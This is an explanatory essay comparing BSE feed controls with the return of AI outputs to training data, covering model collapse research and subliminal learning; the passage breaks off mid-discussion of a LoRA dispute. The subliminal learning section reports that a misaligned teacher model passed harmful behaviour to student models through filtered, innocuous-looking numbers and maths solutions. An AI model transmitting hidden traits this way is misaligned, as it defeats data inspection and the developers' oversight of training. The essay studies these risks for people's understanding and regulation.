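# Feed bans after the BSE crisis and the regulation of AI-generated training data

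## How cattle feed spread BSE, and how model outputs return to training

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. It spread through British herds in the 1980s because cattle feed contained the processed remains of other cattle, some of them infected. Some people who ate infected beef later died of a human form of the disease. Governments first banned certain feeds, then regulated the most infectious tissues, introduced animal tracing and testing, and restricted trade.

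An artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from a large collection of text, images or code and then produces more material of the same kind. Some of these outputs end up in the collections used to train later models. In 2023 a group of researchers compared this loop to the one that spread BSE and named the damage it can do to models after mad cow disease.

### Rendering, prions and the five-year gap

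Slaughtering a cow leaves bone, offal, fat and other parts that people do not eat. Renderers cook and grind this waste and separate it into fat and a dry protein meal called meat and bone meal (MBM), which went into British animal feed from the early twentieth century. MBM raised milk yields more than soybeans and other plant proteins did, and British dairy breeds needed a high-protein diet to produce as much milk as they could. Dairy herds therefore ate more MBM than beef herds. Most British beef came from dairy herds, so this difference gave beef eaters little protection.

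The infectious agent in BSE is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold. Prions resist heat and chemicals far better than bacteria do, according to *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy*, a food-safety review by Kumagai, Daikai and Onodera (2019). They multiply only in living animals, so contaminated meal gets no worse in storage. But a calf that eats the meal can grow a large new supply of prions in its brain and spinal cord, and after slaughter those prions can go into the next batch of meal.

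Cattle can get BSE from eating very little infected tissue. British researchers fed calves measured amounts of brainstem from cattle with BSE and estimated that 0.15 grams would infect half the animals that ate it. One calf developed the disease after eating one milligram. Smaller doses took longer to cause disease. Calves given 100 grams developed BSE after 31 to 60 months, those given one gram after 45 to 73 months, and the calf given one milligram after 68 months.

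Estimates from ordinary farm cases put the average time between infection and symptoms at about five years, and the animal looks healthy for most of it. After a one-gram dose, which Kumagai and colleagues treat as close to what British cattle were exposed to on farms, prions typically became detectable in the central nervous system only 97% of the way through the incubation period. Farmers send most beef cattle to slaughter well before the age of five, so abattoirs accepted infected two- and three-year-olds as healthy and sent their waste to the renderer with the rest.

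### What drove the epidemic

British vets identified the first case of BSE in 1986. Government scientists at first suspected that it came from scrapie, a related disease of sheep. They reasoned that sheep remains had always gone into MBM, but that the scrapie agent began to survive processing when renderers changed their methods around 1980, in particular when they stopped using organic solvents to extract fat.

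The BSE Inquiry, which the British government set up in December 1997 under Lord Phillips, rejected this explanation in its report of October 2000. It concluded that the cattle that fell ill in the first years had caught BSE from MBM made from other infected cattle. The disease had probably begun in the 1970s, possibly with a genetic mutation in one animal, and had passed through cattle feed several times before anyone noticed it. The change in rendering had not removed a reliable barrier, because no method in use had ever destroyed agents of this kind completely.

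Some scientists disagreed. A review led by Gabriel Horn in July 2001 did not rule out ordinary scrapie as the origin, according to The Scientist's *BSE origins remain obscure, but the epidemic is clearer*. Farmers in many countries fed MBM to cattle, so proponents of the sheep explanation argue that something else must have set Britain apart. Farmers Weekly's *Scrapie named as BSE cause* describes a review that pointed to the British sheep flock, the largest in the European Union between 1970 and 1985, with 5,000 to 10,000 cases of scrapie a year. The same review held that changes in rendering could have let ten times as much of the agent survive, and noted that from 1970 calves ate feed containing MBM from their first or second week of life. Kumagai and colleagues still gave the solvent explanation in 2019.

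This dispute is about where the first infections came from and how much of the agent survived the cooker. Both sides accept that MBM carried the disease, and on either account feeding cattle remains to cattle multiplied it. That spread matters more than the origin when designing controls, since a rule that keeps cattle remains out of cattle feed breaks the cycle however it began. The origin does affect how long such a rule has to last, because a country that has eliminated the epidemic strain can still have a new first case. In 2004 researchers in France and Italy found two further types of BSE, which seem to arise spontaneously in cattle, and by November 2018 surveillance programmes around the world had found 135 such cases.

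Reported BSE cases in the United Kingdom rose from 446 in 1987 to 37,280 in 1992, then fell below ten a year after 2010. By September 2000, vets had diagnosed BSE in more than 170,000 British cattle and fewer than 1,500 cattle abroad, and Britain had slaughtered over 4.7 million cattle. The BSE Inquiry traced most of the foreign cases to British animals or British feed. Cases peaked in 2001 and 2002 in many other European countries, and in 2006 in Japan.

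The human disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), is also fatal and struck unusually young people. Between 1995 and 2014, doctors recorded 177 definite or probable cases in the United Kingdom, 27 in France and 25 elsewhere. That is far fewer than many people feared in the 1990s, but more people may be infected than have fallen ill. British researchers examined 32,441 appendixes removed in routine operations and found the abnormal protein in 16, or about one person in 2,000. Nobody knows how many of those carriers, if any, will fall ill.

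### From training data to outputs and back

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, software has the model predict the next word or piece of a word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. After an enormous number of these steps, the model can write fluent text, and developers call it a base model. They then train it further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers, or tasks with checkable results to make the assistant that the public uses. Image models learn from pictures by a different procedure but on the same principle.

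This procedure shifts the numbers in the same way whether a person or another model wrote the text. Model outputs reach the training data by three routes.

The first is the open web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, has scanned the public web since 2008 and gives its archive away. A single scan averages 2.74 billion page captures, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), and filtered text from the archive is used to train the most widely used language models. A shop might post a product description written by a chatbot, which the crawler stores and a developer downloads two years later, without anyone intending to add machine-written text to the training data. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that a developer cannot be certain where any one example came from, which makes the machine-written ones hard to filter out.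 The nearest equivalent in the feed trade is cross-contamination, the unintended mixing of banned material into permitted material, as in a mill that makes feed for several species.

Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning model outputs they produce or collect for that purpose. A developer might have a model write a hundred thousand mathematics problems with solutions, discard every solution that fails an automatic check, and train the next model on the rest. *AI’s Mad Loops* (Clark, 2025) lists the attractions of synthetic data: it costs less than real data, is almost unlimited in supply, poses fewer privacy risks in fields such as medicine, and sometimes improves the model. The supply matters most to developers who expect to run short of human writing. The effect of synthetic data seems to depend on the care taken with it. Careless use can cause model collapse, the loss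 of quality or variety when models train repeatedly on model outputs. Selection and curation can reduce that risk or even make the data beneficial.

The remaining route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it takes on the other's abilities. The stronger model answers many prompts, and the weaker one learns to reproduce the answers. Companies do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. An outsider can do it too, with only a paid account and a program that collects the answers. These answers are a kind of synthetic data, used for the narrower purpose of copying what one particular model can do.

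For a regulator, the main difference between these routes is whether the developer knows that a model produced the material. Developers who make synthetic data or distil a model know this and could keep a record of it, but those who download text from the web do not, and the people who posted it may not remember.

Thousands of models draw on shared collections of data and add their outputs to them. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) criticises earlier theory for treating model collapse as a single chain, in which each model's outputs train the next. The paper instead uses the mathematics of epidemics to describe two populations, models and collections of data, that contaminate each other. Cattle and meat and bone meal (MBM) contaminated each other in much the same way.

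### How much of the web comes from models

Three measurements from 2026 indicate roughly how large the web route is. All draw on Common Crawl and use detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled English-language pages for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles. Visokay and colleagues sampled pages in every language and corrected their results for the detectors' mistakes.

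| Measurement | Pages sampled | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues, all pages | 10,000 English-language pages of any age, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing, by one detector | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, newer pages | Pages in the same sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | As above | 35% |
| Graphite | 55,400 English-language articles and listicles, published January 2020 to March 2026 | Mostly AI-generated, averaged over three detectors | 49.9% of those published in early 2026 |
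| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019 to August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited text, by two detectors, corrected for error | 24% of all pages, 32.8% of English-only pages, August 2026 |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from which pages were sampled. The web keeps its old pages, and nothing written before November 2022 can have come from ChatGPT, so a sample of pages of any age gives a lower figure than a sample of new ones. In the Pew data, the figure rises from 10% for pages of any age to 35% for new pages. The 35% is less certain than it looks, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and, as Pew Research Center acknowledges in its methodology, those pages are not a random subset of the web. However, a separate study of the Internet Archive also found a figure of 35% for newly published websites.

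Graphite's figure is higher again, probably because it covers articles and listicles, which companies publish in bulk to attract search traffic. It also describes a single recent quarter, while Pew's newer pages go back to the months when few people used chatbots. A common definition would probably widen the gap, because Pew counted pages with substantial AI editing, while Graphite in most cases counted an article only if more than half of it came from a model. Any such line is somewhat arbitrary when authorship is mixed, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* notes about Graphite's count, since a person may use a model for the outline, the first draft or the final edit.

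The difference between 10% and 32.8% for English pages is the hardest to explain. Pew and Visokay and colleagues used the same archive, one detector in common, and crawls about a month apart. Missed AI text can explain only part of the gap, because if a detector catches seven in ten AI-written pages and flags 10% of a sample, the true share is about 14%. Differences in how the pages were prepared and classified may explain the rest. For example, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and set the detector's threshold differently. Until someone reconciles the two estimates, the AI-written share of English pages is uncertain by a factor of about three.

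The trends also look inconsistent. Graphite found that the share among new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages has risen faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 in the two years before. The share of all pages can rise while the share of new pages stays flat, because new pages keep diluting the old ones. This alone does not explain why the rise sped up, and the faster growth may come from kinds of page that Graphite left out.

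These figures don't measure the share of model outputs in a training set, because developers filter and weight what they download and AI text is unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, which are mostly small businesses and personal pages, against 11.6% for the most-linked sites and about 6% for American government and university domains. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore take in less AI text. The counts also leave out most synthetic data and distillation, because material can pass directly from one model to another without appearing on a public page.

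### Where the comparison came from

The link to BSE dates to July 2023, when *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2023) reported on image models trained on the outputs of earlier image models, generation after generation. Without enough fresh real data, the pictures lost quality or variety. The paper named this condition Model Autophagy Disorder, from the Greek for "self-eating", so that the initials would recall mad cow disease.

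Other researchers were already using "model collapse" for the same kind of decline in language models. Richard Baraniuk, one of the paper's authors, told Clark that he thought the cattle disease was the more apt reference. He also described a "doomsday scenario" in which the disorder, left uncontrolled for many generations, would damage the quality and diversity of data across the whole internet.

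The comparison rests on a shared mechanism, in which one generation's product is fed to the next and the damage grows with each pass. That similarity does not settle how to regulate the loop. Meat and bone meal was a useful protein, and its danger came from a single agent concentrated in a few tissues of a minority of animals. Model outputs are useful to developers too, but it is much less clear what the harmful agent would be, or which part of the material a rule should remove. Feed regulators could also inspect a limited number of rendering plants and mills, whereas anyone can publish a chatbot's text or collect it with a crawler. The question is which government controls on cattle feed worked, and whether any of them could govern the return of model outputs to training.

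## Loss of quality when models train on model outputs

Model collapse is the most studied harm of training models on model outputs. It has no single contaminant comparable to the prion in BSE. Quality can fall even when every output looks normal and every model learns its training data as well as that data allows, because each model learns from a limited sample of what the previous one could produce.

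### How rare cases disappear

If one sentence in a collection of 10,000 mentions a particular rare disease, a perfect model of that collection would mention the disease once in every 10,000 sentences on average. Suppose a developer has this model write 10,000 new sentences, discards the originals and trains a second model on the new ones. Each new sentence has a 99.99% chance of leaving the disease out, so the chance that all of them do is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. In that case the second model can't learn about the disease, and neither can any later model trained only on its output.

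If the disease survives, it might appear once, twice or five times, and the second model treats this accidental count as the true frequency. The count drifts up and down in later rounds, but once it reaches zero it stays there. The same arithmetic gives about a 73% chance that the disease has disappeared after five rounds, and 84% after ten.

Common facts last much longer than rare ones when models train on earlier models' outputs. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the time a chain of models takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A word with 1,000 occurrences therefore lasts about a hundred times as long as one with ten. Sampling error alone damages material that appears only a handful of times in a large collection much sooner than material the collection covers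 well.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe other errors that add to this one in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A model may be too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to measurements with two peaks, and the training procedure may favour some solutions over others. The resulting mistakes go into the next generation's training data. They call the stage at which rare cases go missing "early collapse". By "late collapse", the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often have much less variety.

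Developers can speed up the loss of quality through the settings they choose for generating text. Setting a language model's temperature below 1 makes likely words more likely and unlikely words rarer. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that this makes the text less random but also removes rare cases from the next model's training data.

### The first experiments

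Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial collection as large as the original, which they used to train the next model, and they repeated the process for several generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

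Each model's score was its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words it is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity on real text worsened from 20 to 28 when the training data kept none of the original articles, but only slightly when every generation's data included a random 10% of the original data. The second run also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain the whole difference.

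The decline was easier to see in the text than in the perplexity score. Given a passage about the building of medieval church towers, the first model continued with some muddled architectural history, while the model nine generations later produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition might be the whole problem and penalised the models for repeating themselves, but this doubled the perplexity. Even so, the later models had still learned much of the task from generated text, since OPT-125m had scored 115 before any training on the articles.

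Alemohammad and colleagues, who coined the name Model Autophagy Disorder, compared three ways of training image models on pictures generated by earlier models. In the first, each model trained only on generated pictures. Faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation, and the damage was obvious by the fifth. Handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth. In the second, they kept the original real pictures in every training set, which slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the third, they added fresh real pictures each time. With enough fresh pictures, quality and variety stopped falling and settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was.

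In tests, favouring the best-looking outputs, as most developers do, kept the pictures sharp but made them lose variety faster. After ten generations, the digits from one chain of models still looked real, but they had all become near-copies of a single set of ten. A developer who judges a model by the quality of individual outputs could easily miss this loss of variety.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

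Later work found milder results, and sometimes no collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that in some experiments a small proportion of synthetic data does significant damage, while in others real data limits or prevents collapse. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers handle the old data differently and define collapse differently.

Most of the early experiments discarded each generation's data before the next. The web keeps its old pages, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared discarding with accumulating. Their mathematical example is linear regression, in which the model is a formula that predicts a number by weighting several inputs. They start with *T* real examples, each with *d* inputs and an answer that includes random noise of variance σ². They fit the formula, use it to generate *T* new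 answers with the same amount of noise, and fit again. The first model's expected error is

σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error after the first. If the batches accumulate instead, the newest one makes up only 1/*n* of the collection at generation *n*, so its noise shifts the formula by only 1/*n* as much. Because the error measure squares this shift, the newest batch adds only 1/*n*² as much error as the first. The total error after *n* generations is therefore the first generation's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

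The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. The last column gives the error, by the same reasoning, for a developer who collects a new batch of real examples each time.

| Generation | Synthetic batches replace the old data | Synthetic batches accumulate | Real batches accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | about 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | about 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | about 0.1 |
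| Limit | none | 1.645 | 0 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues count the middle result as avoiding collapse, because the error stays bounded however long the loop runs. But ten batches of real data would have cut the error to a tenth, so the developer who accumulated synthetic data ends up with about fifteen times the error of one who found real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work that identified eight definitions of model collapse. The middle result is collapse under the strictest definition, which counts any increase in error compared with real data alone, but not under one that requires the error to keep growing.

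The experiments mostly agreed with the formula. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on short children's stories. Replacing the stories with generated ones raised the error at each round, while adding generated stories to the originals kept it level or lowered it. Models trained on a purely synthetic collection that grew as fast as the combined one still got worse, though more slowly. The benefit therefore came from the original stories and not just from having more text. Models of molecules behaved similarly over eight rounds.

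Accumulating data worked less well for images of faces. The error still rose slowly, and although the generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, rarer details such as glasses and accessories disappeared.

### When a small share is enough to do damage

A more pessimistic result came six months later from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They also used linear regression, but asked what happens when a developer keeps enlarging a collection that always contains the same proportion of synthetic examples. For large collections their formula for the error comes down to

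σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²,

where *n* is now the number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² measures how far the synthetic answers depart from the real ones. The first term shrinks as the collection grows. The second does not depend on *n* at all, so it sets a floor that no amount of extra data can lower. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping.

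The 1% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the formula squares the share. If σ² and *c*² both equal 1, a synthetic share of 10% puts the floor at 0.01, which begins to dominate at about 100 examples for each input. A share of 1% puts the floor at 0.0001, which begins to dominate only at about 10,000. Most developers would never notice the lower floor, but those who train on the largest collections might, and they spend the most on extra data.

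Giving synthetic examples less weight removes the floor on error only if their weight falls almost to zero. Poor synthetic data generally harmed larger models more than smaller ones. In a test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the gains from more data. Dohmatob and colleagues expected the gains to stop eventually, but they observed only the slowdown.

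This result depends on the assumption that the synthetic examples are always wrong to the same degree. That assumption fits a web full of text from one outdated chatbot. If newer and better models write the new pages, the mismatch shrinks over time and the floor falls with it.

### How much fresh human data is enough

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a model that estimates a bell curve in several dimensions. In each round, the developer adds a batch that mixes fresh real data with data from the current model, without knowing which is which. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the estimate eventually converges on the true curve if the share of real data is fixed at any level above zero, or if it shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

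"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. The cost depends on the synthetic share of each new batch:

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Growth in data needed to halve the error in the mean |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

When most examples are real, synthetic ones do limited harm, and extra data improves the model as much as usual. Once more than half are synthetic, that benefit declines. In one simulation with 90% synthetic data, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall. Sorting real from synthetic examples also helps most in this range. With a million examples, 90% to 95% of them synthetic, perfect sorting helped about as much as multiplying the useful data by a thousand.

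New web pages seem to be near or below the halfway mark, at 35% in the Pew sample and about half in Graphite's count of articles. The table doesn't apply directly to these shares, because a language model has to learn far more than the centre of a bell curve. Turgeman and Tirer also tested their idea on an image model, using small colour photographs. Every mixture that included fresh real pictures improved on the first generation, and the ranking matched the theory. When the synthetic share was high, however, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

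Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, reach a much less reassuring result for models that choose among a fixed list of possible outputs, as a language model does with its vocabulary. An earlier guarantee of stability relied on a measure of distance that makes almost any two models look close when the list is long. With a better measure, the ratio of human to synthetic data has to grow faster than the length of the list to the power of 2.5. Leaving constant factors aside, a list of 1,000 outputs would need more than 30 million human examples for every synthetic one.

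No developer trains on anything like that ratio, and language models with far longer lists work well. The figure is best understood as an amount that is certainly enough, though developers may need far less. Together, the two papers show that some human data is necessary and that a constant supply helps a great deal, but neither gives a number that a regulator could write into a rule. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion using a simple model of language. In that model, training on synthetic data alone always led to collapse, and mixing in real data helped only if the developer chose the amount of synthetic data carefully.

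Most research on collapse follows a single line of models, each trained partly or wholly on the outputs of earlier ones. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, consider many models that learn from one another, and draw an arrow from each model to those that use its outputs. In their example, a model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does a second model that learns from both the first and a reliable source. A third model has no direct access to reliable sources but learns from a model that does, and it does not collapse. On this account, second-hand data is safe as long as none of it comes from a model that is cut off from reliable data. In practice, a developer who downloads text from the web cannot trace those arrows.

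### When synthetic data improves a model

Developers now routinely train language models on synthetic data, as Marchi and colleagues note, yet the leading models have kept improving. Turgeman and Tirer treat this as the puzzle that theory has to explain. Part of the explanation is that commercial training rarely resembles the closed loops of the first experiments.

The most important difference is outside information. According to *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), nobody had yet found a way to completely prevent the decline in a closed loop, where no information comes from outside. A verifier that selects the synthetic data counts as outside information. If a developer discards the solutions or programs that fail an automatic check, the next model trains on examples that are better than the previous model's average output.

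Verification takes a lot of computing power, and the result is only as good as the verifier, as Marchi and colleagues point out. It works best for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and less well for a biography or a poem. A verifier also cannot restore what the model no longer produces. Filtering may even worsen the loss. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) cites work in which a filter that compared outputs with local reference data removed the globally rare cases first.

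Synthetic data also helps when a stronger model produces it for a weaker one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, wrote the children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as their "real" data. Even language models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write simple, coherent English from those stories. Distillation works on the same principle, and Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model can learn from entirely synthetic labels. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic data. Little quality is lost when a model trains once on the outputs of a good teacher model, whereas the experiments that ended in collapse repeated the process many times with teachers that were no better than the models they trained.

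In simulations by Alemohammad and colleagues, modest amounts of synthetic data improved results when fresh real data was scarce, because the synthetic examples carried information from real examples that earlier models had seen. The benefit shrank as real data became more plentiful, and synthetic data did harm past a certain amount. That amount was smaller when the developer favoured good-looking outputs. This suggests that synthetic data is most useful in fields such as medical imaging, where real examples are hard to get, and riskier as an addition to a collection that is already large.

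Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations accounts for the progress of commercial models. Most companies have not disclosed how thoroughly they filter synthetic content out of their training data, according to *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries. Continued progress shows that any damage from training on model outputs has been smaller than the gains from better methods, more computing power and careful selection. It is weaker evidence that models have kept rare knowledge, which could decline while the average score rises.

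### Who bears the loss

Model collapse can be detected sooner than BSE, and it harms the developer first. An infected cow looked healthy for years, and the losses fell largely on farmers and people who ate beef, not on the renderer who had made the meal. A developer can test a new model before releasing it. Xie and Hu list the warning signs: the most common words take a growing share of the output, the variety of phrases falls, extra training data brings smaller gains, and performance on rare subjects gets worse early. A developer who misses these signs has paid for a poor model, and customers can move to a competitor. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to control the use of model outputs in training, whereas renderers mostly lacked such a reason to control what went into feed.

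Small amounts of contamination are also less dangerous in training data than they were in feed. A trace of infected brain could give a calf BSE, because prions multiply inside the animal. In the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, the lasting damage depends on the square of the synthetic share, so diluting the synthetic data tenfold cuts that damage a hundredfold. Fresh human text can also make later models in a declining chain more accurate, whereas clean feed did not help a cow that was already infected.

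Shumailov and colleagues call the defects caused by training on model outputs irreversible, and Xie and Hu agree that recovery is nearly impossible. This is true if developers have discarded the original data, but a developer who has kept an older model and the human text it was trained on can go back to them and train again.

These differences weaken the case for treating model outputs like meat and bone meal, at least on grounds of quality. But the commercial incentive only protects what the developer measures and what customers will pay for. Zhang and colleagues trained a chain of image models on small pictures of clothing and accessories, randomly disturbing the generated pictures between rounds. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, so a developer who counted bags would have seen nothing wrong. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57%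 of their original share, and other items had changed enough to be classified as bags.

Speakers of small languages could lose in this way. Suppose a language has 1,000 pages of human writing online and someone adds 9,000 machine-written ones. Its synthetic share is now 90%. In Turgeman and Tirer's bell-curve model, halving the error at that share takes 32 times as much data, which the language does not have. The same 9,000 pages would make no measurable difference to English. A developer who does not test the smaller language will not notice the decline, and has few customers there to lose. The theory predicts the most damage for speakers of small languages, but this is an inference from theory because the language experiments described above all used English.

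People who need uncommon knowledge, such as the treatment for a rare disease or a repair manual for a machine discontinued decades ago, are in a similar position. Shumailov and colleagues warn that low-probability events often matter to marginalised groups, and that a model needs them to describe complex systems. A model that has lost the rare case may give a fluent answer based on the common one, and users who need to ask probably don't know enough to notice the substitution. The comparison with BSE is closer here because the person harmed can't see the problem in the product.

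The remaining group is developers who enter the field late. Shumailov and colleagues describe a first-mover advantage for those who collected web text before chatbots were in wide use. Every company that runs a popular chatbot increases the machine-written share of the web but bears only part of the resulting harm, since its competitors train on the same pages. Established companies can still draw on their older collections and on records of how people use their products. Newcomers have fewer such sources, although access to older human text varies and depends partly on policy.

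Newcomers also cannot easily inspect the data on offer. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic material in training data, points out that earlier studies of model collapse gave no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. A developer who buys or downloads such a collection may discover the problem only after paying to train a model on it. The developer would still find out much sooner than British farmers did, but the cost of one failed training run could put a small company out of business.

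## Hidden traits that pass from model to model

Subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that shows no sign of the trait, is the closest AI parallel to an infectious agent. Xie and Hu point out that it differs from model collapse in that it takes one round of training instead of many, the model that picks up the trait need not perform any worse, and the trait may be harmless or harmful.

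### The number experiments

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported the effect in July 2025, and the journal *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. The researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue short lists of numbers. A filter deleted every answer that contained anything but numbers in the required format. It removed 23% to 38% of the answers, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Cloud, Le and colleagues then trained a student, a second copy of the original model with no instruction about owls, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

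The student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The control is needed because training on any lists of numbers might shift a model's preferences.

Teachers also passed on traits through computer code and step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. One teacher was misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers did not want. Students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. So did students trained on its mathematics solutions, even when the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless.

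Scientific American reported that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected the filter had missed some meaningful reference to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not match them to a trait better than chance. The researchers had also searched the data with other models and read many examples, and found no sign of the traits.

The researchers' best evidence against a missed reference to owls is that the effect mostly failed between different base models. If the numbers had a meaning connected with owls, any capable model should pick it up. But numbers from a teacher built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed students built on the same model and not students built on Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting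 point. The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the claim to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this pattern. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same set of adjustable numbers, and a small change Δ to those numbers gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* describe how the model's outputs on some text respond to small changes in the numbers. On that text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by roughly *J*Δ. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's numbers in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

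Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²,

which cannot be negative. So a small step of training on any of the teacher's outputs, even lists of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher or at worst no further away. A student built on a different base model has a different *J*, and then nothing forces the two changes to line up.

The theorem gives only the direction of a single very small training step, so it does not predict how far a student will move in real training or whether the trait will appear in its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which the student learns a steering vector from the teacher's data. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that can often produce a trait when researchers add it to the values a model computes as it writes. Preferences that a steering vector could not produce, such as those for raccoons and frogs,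 did not pass to students. Part of the steering vector is specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between models is weaker.

This account works best for simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on more complex traits, including a skill the student did not have before. A single steering vector only partly reproduced the skills. The students never matched their teachers, but the result makes it less safe to assume that subliminal learning only transmits simple preferences, such as a favourite animal.

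### Traits in ordinary sentences

Few developers train models on lists of random numbers, so Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary English in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They discarded any paraphrase that contained words associated with the animal or that a second model scored at 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness to the original. They trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, and a comparison student on paraphrases the same model wrote without the instruction.

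| Teacher's favourite | Rise in the student's preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The researchers then had the dolphin and eagle teachers paraphrase insults to their favourite animals, for example that dolphins are bullies. Students trained on this text still came to favour the insulted animal, and the effect was about the same size, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

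The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the experiment used one model as both teacher and student. No human panel checked the paraphrases, although a second AI judge rejected only about 2% of those it rechecked. Even so, the result is a serious problem for any rule that relies on reading the data, because an inspector could approve every sentence and still miss the trait. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it may work better.

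### A dispute over the training method

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of further training that saves computing power by leaving the model's original numbers unchanged and training a small add-on. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that LoRA itself causes the effect. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all of the model's numbers. If they were right, developers could avoid the problem by training the whole model.

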